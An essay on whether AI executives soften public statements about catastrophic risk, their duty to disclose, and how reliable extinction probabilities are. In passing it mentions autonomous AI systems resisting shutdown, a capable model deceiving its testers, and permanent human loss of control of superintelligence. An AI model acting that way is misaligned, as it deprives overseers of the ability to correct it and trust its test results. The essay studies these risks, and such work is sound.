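# Reasons AI executives give for not stating their beliefs about catastrophic risk

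## What AI executives say about catastrophic risk and what they are said to hold back

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Several of the people who run these companies have said publicly that the technology could lead to mass death or human extinction. A few have given a percentage, while others acknowledge the danger but decline to say how likely they think it is. In September 2026, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic accused many executives of describing the danger more mildly to journalists than they do in private. Whether executives may keep such beliefs to themselves is a moral and legal question.

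### Terms

Catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. These outcomes don't always occur together. An engineered pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave the survivors in control, and people might permanently lose control of AI systems without dying. A percentage estimate of the risk therefore means little unless the speaker says which outcome it covers and by what date.

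A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. P(doom) is an informal term for a person's credence that AI will lead to catastrophe, and people often quote it without defining "doom" or giving a time limit. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, describes "doom" as a catch-all that covers both people using AI to build biological weapons and autonomous systems that resist shutdown. Axios adds that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

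Estimates also lose details when others repeat them. Basir (2026), in *Can AI cause human extinction?*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent over the next 30 years. Axios gives the same range for extinction but omits the 30-year period.

Reticence means leaving a belief unstated, which differs from lying and from misleading. Suppose an executive privately puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2036 at 15 percent, and a journalist asks for her estimate. She is reticent if she declines to give a number. She lies if she says the chance is practically nil. She misleads if she says only that her company's newest model passed all its safety tests, because even if that is true, the journalist will conclude that she sees little danger.

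Someone who declines to give a probability of catastrophe is not holding back a belief if they have not settled on a figure. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 post in which Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he did not know his probabilities "on literal extinction". He still expressed concern, calling the current pace "frankly terrifying" and writing that humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a safe path.

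### The public record

In the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023), signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Basir, they included Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, and leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic. The organizers wanted a short text because, they said, "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50 percent.

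Musk and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, have gone further. Axios reports that Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent, and *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives his range as 10 to 20 percent. Neither account says what period the estimate covers. Amodei gave his best-known figure at a conference in Washington in September 2025, when he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, he meant scenarios that could destabilize society, create existential threats or lead to severe misuse of AI. That is broader than extinction, and arguably broader than catastrophic risk, since a society can be destabilized without mass death. Yet a year later Axios listed the 25 percent alongside Hinton's and Musk's numbers as echoing an estimate of the risk of human extinction.

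By then Amodei had stopped giving such figures. On CNN in September 2026, Anderson Cooper asked him whether he believed AI could kill all humans and what percentage he would assign to it. Amodei gave no number, saying that the chance depends on which path the industry takes. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* quotes the exchange at length. Speaking of his earlier percentages, Amodei mentioned "some chance that things go wrong, but it's not all that high". It is unclear whether he was giving his present view or explaining what the old numbers were meant to convey. If it was his present view, listeners who remembered the 25 percent could not tell whether his estimate had fallen or whether he regards one in four as not very high.

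Ibrahim also declines to give a probability of human extinction. In an interview with *Fortune* in August 2026, she dismissed such estimates as "just guessing", but was firm that the risk is "not zero". Basir quotes her as saying it would be irresponsible "not to keep talking about existential risks".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", as Isaac and Conger recall in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. In September 2026 he told Shontell, in her paraphrase, that no gamble with humanity is OK. That remark is about how much risk anyone should tolerate and leaves open how much Altman thinks there is. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that month, was more specific about outcomes. He expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence (AI far more capable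 than any human) if they build it without better methods of keeping it in line with human intentions, and Axios quotes him as writing that in that case "most people could die".

By contrast, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told CBS News that "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" and put the chance at 0 percent (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies depend on, so it has a large stake in the debate. Some reports widened his claim. NDTV Profit's *AI Doomsday By 2030?* (2026) carried a syndicated story in which Huang denies that AI poses any extinction risk, though the words it quotes are about 2030. Huang also rejected President Trump's description of fears about AI as a "hoax". Taken at face value, his 0 percent is a stated belief, so he is not an example of an executive holding back.

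| Date | Speaker | Statement | Outcome | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Ibrahim, with leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic | Reducing the risk should be a global priority | Human extinction | None given | Center for AI Safety; Basir |
| Undated | Musk | Up to 20% | "Doom"; one report places it among extinction estimates | None given | Axios; Shontell |
| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly", including severe misuse and social destabilization | None given | Axios; Mint |
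| August 2026 | Ibrahim | "Not zero"; no figure | Human extinction | None given | Basir |
| September 2026 | Christiano | Expects it, if superintelligence comes without better alignment; no figure | Permanent loss of control, then possibly mass death | None given | Axios |
| September 2026 | Altman | No gamble with humanity is OK; no figure | Not defined | None given | Shontell |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Declines a single figure | AI killing all humans (Cooper's question) | None given | The Tribune |
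| September 2026 | Huang | 0% | "The end of the world" | 2030 | CBS News |

Only Huang ties his figure to a date. The three percentages in the table also concern different things, so they are not a reliable way to rank the speakers by how worried they are.

Outsiders sometimes attribute higher numbers to the same people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV in *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that the heads of the major AI companies put the chance of extinction at "10 to 20, 30, even 50 per cent" if they succeed in building superintelligence. He did not say who holds which estimate. The 50 percent figure is twice the highest in the table and, unlike Musk's and Amodei's figures, is conditional on building superintelligence. Russell may know of private remarks, or he may have been speaking loosely.

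### The claim that executives say more in private

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He denied that this was a marketing stunt and claimed that, on the contrary, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people "express fear privately". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces the posts, in which Coxon names no executive and reports no one's private estimate of the risk.

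Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend) at Anthropic, answered less than an hour and a half later. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and he put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10 percent. Unlike Musk and Amodei, he specified both an outcome and a period for his percentage. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve AI systems.

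Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors, also agreed, writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anna Wang of Anthropic called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone, Zeteo reports. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic responded by stressing that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

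All of this is testimony, and most of it is about what people inside the companies believe rather than whether executives speak differently in public. Hubinger endorsed the post that contained the charge about softened wording, but everything he added was about the belief in extinction risk. Marks's remark about seniority is more relevant, because if he is right, the people who speak to the press most often are also among the most worried. But he offered it as an impression, not a survey finding, and two people who both put the risk at 5 percent can still differ in how much they worry about it.

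Coxon had little financial reason to exaggerate on Anthropic's behalf. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, although he still owns equity in OpenAI. This suggests he is sincere, but he may not have heard many executives, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He also told Mills that serious leaders in the industry were "on record" as expecting the potential for human extinction. So by his account executives have not hidden the danger altogether, and the alleged gap between what they believe and what they say is one of tone or degree.

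A few days later, Amodei made a harsher accusation, telling CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied to people" about whether the technology had risks. This carries some weight because he is a serving chief executive, but he names no company or particular lie in the interview. The accusation also differs from what Coxon described, because a person can soften her wording without denying that a risk exists.

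The closest thing to documentary support is a staff group chat that reporters for *The New York Times* saw. Isaac and Conger report that one Anthropic employee wrote there of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying", and then, "It's just public-facing now". These messages are better evidence than recollection because the employees were writing to one another and had no audience to impress. They show that some staff had been saying privately what Coxon said publicly. But the employees are unnamed, and the quoted messages don't show what any executive believes. The supportive posts on X have a further weakness, because people who agreed with a post that was already spreading fast had more reason to speak up than colleagues who thought it overblown.

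Stronger corroboration would compare a private and a public statement by the same executive about the same outcome and period. The private statement could come from emails, board minutes or testimony under oath. An anonymous survey of senior staff could provide similar evidence about a whole company if it defined the outcome and the deadline, and if someone compared the answers with what those staff had told the press. Without such evidence, it is credible that Coxon's charge applies to some unnamed executives, but it remains unproven for any particular one.

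### Reasons offered for silence

Some of the reasons for withholding an estimate, or for not sounding an alarm, come from executives themselves:

- Any number would be a guess (Ibrahim).
- A single number hides the choices on which the outcome depends (Amodei).
- Frightening people is unnecessary and irresponsible (Huang, who aims this at other people's warnings and does not say that he is holding back a fear of his own).

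Commentators attribute the rest to executives:

- Blunt warnings cost a speaker credibility and influence. Coxon implies this motive when he writes that executives want "to sound sensible".
- Warnings invite the charge of hype. Huang made that charge himself, saying of AI leaders who warn of doom that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", as Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.
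- Politicians may retaliate against a company whose leaders sound the alarm.
- A frank estimate could move markets or spoil a share sale. Isaac and Conger note that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public, but quote no executive who gives this as a reason for silence.
- Securities law limits what a company may say around the filing of an S-1, the registration statement it submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.
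- Plaintiffs could quote the estimate in a lawsuit.
- Explaining the estimate could reveal information that helps someone cause harm.
- The news could itself injure the people who hear it, a worry that doctors have sometimes had about a grave diagnosis.

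## The duty to disclose and what it takes to defeat it

An executive needs an excuse for silence only if she has a duty to speak. The head of an AI company has no duty to disclose most of her beliefs, such as her views on religion. But she does have a duty to disclose how likely she thinks it is that her company's work will cause mass death, because the people who might die have a claim to know about the risk, she is helping to create it, and she has evidence that they lack.

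### Why an executive might owe the public a statement

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares releasing a powerful AI model to a taxi driver considering whether to jump a rising drawbridge with a passenger and two of the passenger's family members in the car. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first, and Häggström complains that Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Asking the passengers is also of little use unless the driver tells them how dangerous he thinks the jump is.

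Häggström admits that the comparison is imperfect. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, and individual consent doesn't transfer well from medicine to projects that affect everyone, because giving each person a veto would stop all such projects. He argues instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Voters can hardly be well informed if the people closest to the technology don't share their assessment of it. So people can have a claim to know about a risk even if no individual has the right to stop it.

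The executive's part in creating the risk makes that claim stronger. In *The Right and the Good*, the philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) held that the duty not to injure others is separate from the duty to help them, and more stringent. An astronomer who spots an incoming asteroid should warn people because a warning would help them. An AI executive has that reason too, but she also has the more stringent duty not to injure them, because her company is building the thing that may do so.

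Ross does not include a duty to disclose in his list of basic duties, but his explanation of the duty not to lie suggests how to derive one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he thought that a lie injures the person who hears it and also breaks an implicit promise, made by anyone who enters a conversation, to use language to convey real opinions. An executive who gives interviews about AI safety makes this promise, unlike someone who never discusses AI risk, and she comes close to breaking it if she gives only the reassuring part of her opinion.

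An executive's belief about catastrophic risk is useful to other people because of the evidence behind it. She may have seen unreleased models, failed tests and disagreements among her own researchers. If everything she knew were already public, her estimate would deserve no special weight.

The duty is fairly modest. It requires an executive to say which outcome she has in mind and roughly how likely she thinks it is, or to say that she doesn't know. If she thinks the risk is tiny, she fulfills the duty by saying so.

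### The case against such a duty

The strongest objection is that a company owes the public evidence, not beliefs. Test results, accidents and known flaws are facts about the product, while an executive's estimate of the risk is a fact about her and depends partly on her temperament. Two executives might study the same results and put the risk of human extinction at 1 percent and 20 percent, and neither figure would reveal anything new about the model. Publishing the figures could even do harm if people deferred to a famous executive and stopped looking at the evidence.

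The philosopher Sissela Bok's distinction between lies and secrets gives this objection some support. Lee, in *Bok*, quotes her as writing that lying is presumed wrong unless justified, while secrecy is not. On this view, critics of a silent executive have to show why the executive should speak.

The objection would succeed if companies published all their evidence and the public could interpret it unaided. But the public needs help interpreting test results. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a capable model might deceive its testers. A company could therefore publish results that showed no danger while its chief executive privately doubted that the tests would detect it. Anyone relying on the results would need to know about that doubt.

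Companies also have reasons to withhold some of their evidence, such as protecting trade secrets and security. When they do, the public may be able to learn what that evidence suggests only from an executive's overall judgment. The case for disclosing that judgment therefore gets stronger as a company withholds more evidence.

People already expect other experts to say what they believe. A surgeon who gives a patient his scans but won't say whether she expects him to survive is withholding what he most needs to know. She can justify this only by invoking therapeutic privilege, a narrow exception for disclosures that would themselves seriously harm the patient.

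Still, the objection limits the duty. The duty is weak for an executive who has no inside evidence, and a number is more useful when it comes with reasons, because listeners can then check the reasons and allow for the executive's temperament. If two well-placed executives really disagree by a factor of twenty, the public learns that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

### How a duty can be defeated

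Ross called duties of this sort *prima facie* duties. A prima facie duty is a real moral consideration that becomes a person's actual duty unless a weightier one conflicts with it. His example is a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose. He thought one should break the promise if doing so would prevent a serious accident. The promise would still carry moral weight, but less than the duty to relieve distress.

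In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock describes two ways a reason for believing something can fail. He imagines someone who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells him that some swans aren't. Pollock calls Herbert's statement a *rebutting* defeater, because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, whom the observer trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement is an *undercutting* defeater, because it stops Herbert's word from counting as a reason without giving any evidence about the color of swans. It also restores the original conclusion, since Herbert's word was the only reason to reject it.

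Pollock wrote about belief, but he traces the term "defeasible" to the philosophy of law, and his distinction also applies to duties with a small adjustment. A reason *overrides* a duty when it outweighs it, as the accident outweighs the appointment. A reason *undercuts* a duty when it removes the basis for it. If the friend calls to cancel, for example, the promise no longer binds. Here "undercut" is used a little more loosely than in Pollock, to include cases where the basis was missing from the start. Someone who has formed no estimate, like Wolfe at OpenAI, therefore has no duty to give a figure, but may still have a duty to admit being worried.

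Someone who breaks an appointment to prevent an accident should call the friend as soon as she can. Similarly, an executive whose duty to disclose is overridden should say as much as she safely can now, and the rest when the danger has passed. If the duty is undercut, she has nothing to make up for. An excuse can also be defeated, as Herbert's testimony was. If an executive stays silent because she predicts panic, and the prediction turns out to be baseless, her duty to disclose returns.

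Ross offered no formula for weighing duties against each other and wrote that the most anyone can reach is a "considered opinion". But he ranked avoiding harm above doing good, so the claim that disclosure would injure people is a stronger reason to override the duty to disclose than the claim that silence will help the company do more good. Promises to employees and investors also count. The executive's own wealth counts for much less, since Ross thought that a large part of duty consists in respecting other people's rights and interests, however much one loses by doing so.

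### Five questions for any excuse

Five questions help to show whether a reason for silence defeats the duty, and how much silence it justifies:

1. Is the factual premise true?
2. Does the reason support silence, or only careful wording?
3. Does it apply to the speaker's overall judgment, or only to some details?
4. Does the speaker apply it equally to good news?
5. Could the speaker state the reason openly to the people she is keeping in the dark?

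The last question is Bok's publicity test. As Fullinwider paraphrases it in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, someone tempted to lie first considers whether a truthful alternative exists and what harm the lie would do, including to the general practice of telling the truth. Then they try their reasoning on friends and colleagues, and on people whose outlook differs from their own. If they can't consult anyone, they have to imagine how reasonable people in other positions would respond. Bok wanted this outside check because people planning a lie easily convince themselves that it serves a good cause, while those who have been deceived rarely agree.

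Bok designed the test for lies, but it also fits silence when there is a duty to speak, because silence then needs a justification too. Stating the reason for silence can give away the secret. An executive who says "I won't tell you my estimate because it would frighten you" has already told her listeners a good deal about it. The solution is to apply the test to a general policy, which she could announce before anyone knew her estimate. Immanuel Kant's 1795 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works this way. It holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. The Encyclopedia points out that only the principle has to be compatible with publicity, so the details can stay secret. For example, citizens can accept a policy of hiding protected witnesses without learning where any of them live.

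Not every philosopher accepts the test. *Publicity in morality* recalls Henry Sidgwick's view that even the true principles of morality should perhaps remain secret, if publicizing them would do less good than concealing them. If he was right, a reason might justify silence even if the speaker could never admit to it. But an executive who judges that secrecy does more good may also profit from it, and Bok thought people judge their own excuses least reliably when they stand to gain. So failing the publicity test is strong evidence against an excuse, but not proof.

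### A worked example: the doubtful bridge

Suppose an engineer who helped design a busy bridge comes to believe, partly from unpublished sensor readings, that it has a 2 percent chance of collapsing within the next year. A collapse would kill about 50 people, so the expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 50, or one. The only other route is a mountain road. If all the traffic moved there for the year, accidents would kill about three more people. When a reporter asks her how safe the bridge is, she declines to answer because she expects frightened drivers to switch to the more dangerous road.

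Her excuse depends on how dangerous the mountain road is and whether drivers would switch to it. Accident records can show the first, but the second is a prediction. She could check it against what drivers did after warnings about other bridges. If most of them kept driving across, her excuse is much weaker. If many drivers would switch, her reason is a serious one and might override her duty. It still wouldn't undercut the duty, because the drivers are at risk and she knows something they don't.

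*Does it support silence, or only careful wording?* She could give her estimate and add that the mountain road is about three times as deadly for the same traffic. Drivers who believed her would stay on the bridge, or take the train, which is safer than either. So her reason supports silence only to the extent that people would ignore the comparison. It might also support waiting a few days while the police lower the speed limit on the mountain road.

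*Does it apply to her overall judgment, or only to details?* The fear of alarming drivers applies to her overall judgment, since that is what would alarm them. It gives her no reason to hide the sensor readings from the road authority, which could ban heavy trucks or bring repairs forward. If she had feared sabotage instead, she could have withheld the location of the weakest joint and still said that she was worried about the bridge.

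*Does she apply it equally to good news?* At the opening ceremony, she told reporters that the bridge would last a century. If her excuse had been that nobody can forecast the life of a bridge, that boast would count heavily against it. But the boast is consistent with her actual excuse, because good news keeps drivers on the safer route. Unequal treatment is a warning sign, but it sometimes has an innocent explanation.

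*Could she state it openly?* Suppose she announced in advance that if she ever doubted a bridge and the detour was more dangerous, she would tell the road authority at once and the public a few days later, when the detour was safer. Many drivers would probably accept that. They would be much less likely to accept a year of silence, during which they couldn't choose the train or press for repairs.

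Her reason therefore justifies careful wording and perhaps a short delay. It doesn't justify refusing to answer until the year is over.

### When a sound reason is not the real reason

Suppose the engineer waits only those few days, so her silence is justified. Her firm is also bidding to build another bridge, and it could lose the contract because of bad publicity. If she would have stayed silent even if the mountain road were safe, her concern for drivers is a rationalization. A rationalization is a reason someone offers for their conduct that doesn't explain it, because they would act the same way without it.

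An excuse is valid if its premise is true and it justifies as much silence as the speaker keeps. Whether it is a rationalization depends on the speaker's motive. The engineer's excuse is both valid and a rationalization. If a colleague stayed silent because he sincerely but wrongly believed that drivers would flee to the mountain road, his excuse would be invalid but not a rationalization. Ross separated conduct from motive in a similar way, arguing that people have a duty to do certain acts but no duty to have certain motives. Häggström notes that an explanation for behavior is not automatically an excuse for it. A valid excuse may also not be the speaker's actual reason for staying silent.

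The definition is strict. Suppose the engineer cared about both the drivers and the contract, and either motive alone would have kept her quiet. Her concern for the drivers then counts as a rationalization, even though she sincerely felt it, because it made no difference to what she did.

The publicity test can't show what the engineer's motive was, because a principle can pass the test even when the speaker is acting on something else. How she treats good news and what she does once her reason for waiting no longer applies are better evidence. Once the police have made the mountain road safe, she will publish her estimate if she was worried about drivers, but will look for another reason to wait if she was worried about the contract.

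## Whether personal probabilities of catastrophe are reliable enough to report

Lila Ibrahim's remark that any probability of human extinction would be "just guessing" suggests an argument for silence. The public has a claim to an executive's estimate because it contains information about the danger. If the estimate is only a guess, it contains no such information, so the executive has no duty to disclose it.

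If this argument is right, executives have no duty to publish the figure, even if publishing it would do no harm. Ibrahim doesn't use the argument to excuse silence. She called the risk "not zero" and, according to Basir, said that the tech industry often fails to gauge the risks of its products early on.

### The argument that nobody can estimate the risk

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such figures are guesses. They claim that a forecaster can persuade a skeptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, by deducing the probability from an accepted theory, or by showing a record of good judgment. They argue that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

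Insurers predict a driver's risk of an accident from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. The choice of group might change the estimate by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify, but Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 still resembled other failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For AI risk, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

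A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Even if they are right, their predictions don't show whether people could control such an AI.

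Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only a subjective probability, based on her own judgment. She can still ask people to trust that judgment if it has been reliable before.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 percent scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. One result is weak evidence about a forecaster, but many results show whether she is well calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time.

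Forecasters can't build a track record on human extinction, because it can happen only once and would leave nobody to score their forecasts. If humanity survives to 2036, that won't refute someone who put the chance of extinction by then at 10 percent, because she also put the chance of survival at 90 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to judging a forecaster's estimate of catastrophic risk by her record on other questions. They argue that someone who predicts elections well has shown no skill at predicting something as different as an alien landing. They add that it is hard to tell from a record whether she exaggerates very small risks. To show this, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that she reports 1 percent for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event.

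F is the better forecaster, but G's exaggeration affects only about one event in a hundred and worsens her score very little each time. If G's lowest forecast is ε, the exaggeration worsens her average score by roughly ε³ under the Brier score and ε² under the logarithmic score, another common rule. Luck also affects the scores, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Telling F from G therefore takes about 1/ε⁶ forecasts under the Brier score and 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score. If ε is 0.01, those are a trillion and a hundred million forecasts, respectively.

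This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know whether the risk is 1 percent or one in a million. It matters less for the figures Musk and Amodei have given, which run from 10 to 25 percent. If G never went below 20 percent, the same formula would give 1/0.2⁴, or about 600 forecasts, under the logarithmic score. The formula is rough and the real number could be several times higher, but a habit of exaggeration on that scale would show up in a long record. It is harder to establish whether skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to AI catastrophe.

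### The forecasting tournament and its follow-up

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence on that problem. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held it in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, with money at stake.

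The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25 percent or less and another quarter gave 12 percent or more. Few people changed their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's, because existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. But the gap between the two groups is even larger than in the tournament, with the concerned group's estimate more than 160 times the skeptics'.

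By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. It reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level that month. Both groups overestimated progress on hydrogen costs and carbon capture.

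FRI then compared participants' accuracy on the short-term questions with their estimates of long-term catastrophic risk and found almost no correlation. The test was limited to 38 questions and three years, but it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a good record doesn't identify whom to trust about extinction. It also weakens their advice that anyone who does use such estimates should prefer those of the superforecasters.

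### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in leading venues, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it randomly gave respondents one of three questions:

- The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
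- The control version asked about the same outcomes, but only if people's inability to control advanced AI caused them.
- The dated version asked about the same outcomes within the next 100 years.

The median answer was 5 percent for the general and dated versions of the question and 10 percent for the control version. These medians are inconsistent, because a catastrophe caused by loss of control is only one kind of AI catastrophe and can't be more likely than all kinds together. No individual contradicted himself, since different people answered each version. AI Impacts stresses instead that the median never fell below 5 percent. The surveys therefore support the claim that the typical respondent puts the risk at several percent or more, but a reader can't rely on the difference between 5 and 10.

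Changing the format of the answer may have a much larger effect. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which people saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and then gave answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts responds that, as far as it knows, this has happened only once. It also argues that someone who meant 0.0001 percent but felt obliged to give a whole number would have written 0 or 1, not 5.

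Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 percent. AI Impacts takes this as evidence that the result wasn't due to people who were already very worried about AI. But it also suggests that expertise had little effect on the figure.

Survey results also depend on who responds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction. If many skeptics did the same, the survey's risk estimates are too high, although AI Impacts tries to prevent this by leaving risk out of its invitation. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk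 can also answer very differently from researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50 percent to a similar question before the discussion began.

In September 2026, AI Impacts published its fourth survey, with answers from December 2024. The median for the general question had risen to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a response rate of 10 percent and notes that researchers at frontier companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what people inside the companies believe and can't replace statements from their executives.

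Some people have also described the result more narrowly than the question was asked. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the median view as a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

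Even close agreement wouldn't prove an estimate right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 percent, and 90 percent of the models gave figures between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. These answers probably repeat published polls in the models' training data, so they aren't 241 independent judgments. Executives who read the same forecasts and talk to the same colleagues may also converge on a number without adding new evidence for it.

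### The expert panels of 2026

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI is to kill more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2 percent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly.

The same experts put the chance of a much smaller disaster, one that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 62 percent by 2050. The median superforecaster put it at 70 percent. The experts had been more worried than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but that comparison was about extinction.

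*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports higher probabilities of catastrophe than FRI does, but the results are compatible because the two define catastrophe very differently. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, revising their answers after seeing each other's reasoning. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing much changes, counting more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. FRI's larger catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, and its experts gave that at most a 1 percent chance by 2030, even with rapid AI progress.

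### Deep uncertainty and personal belief

Deep uncertainty means that informed people cannot agree on a model, on probabilities, or on how to value the outcomes. Human extinction from AI fits this definition well. Nobody has a model that others accept, and probability estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. People also disagree about whether the loss of all future generations makes extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

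Narayanan and Kapoor note that a study after the tournament traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. More debate may therefore do little to bring estimates together. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement among experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts on AI, and that the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

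A person can have a probability in mind even if nobody agrees on how to calculate it. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk. In the same interview he called a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. These statements are consistent if he meant in the first that nobody has a method and in the second was expressing how worried he is.

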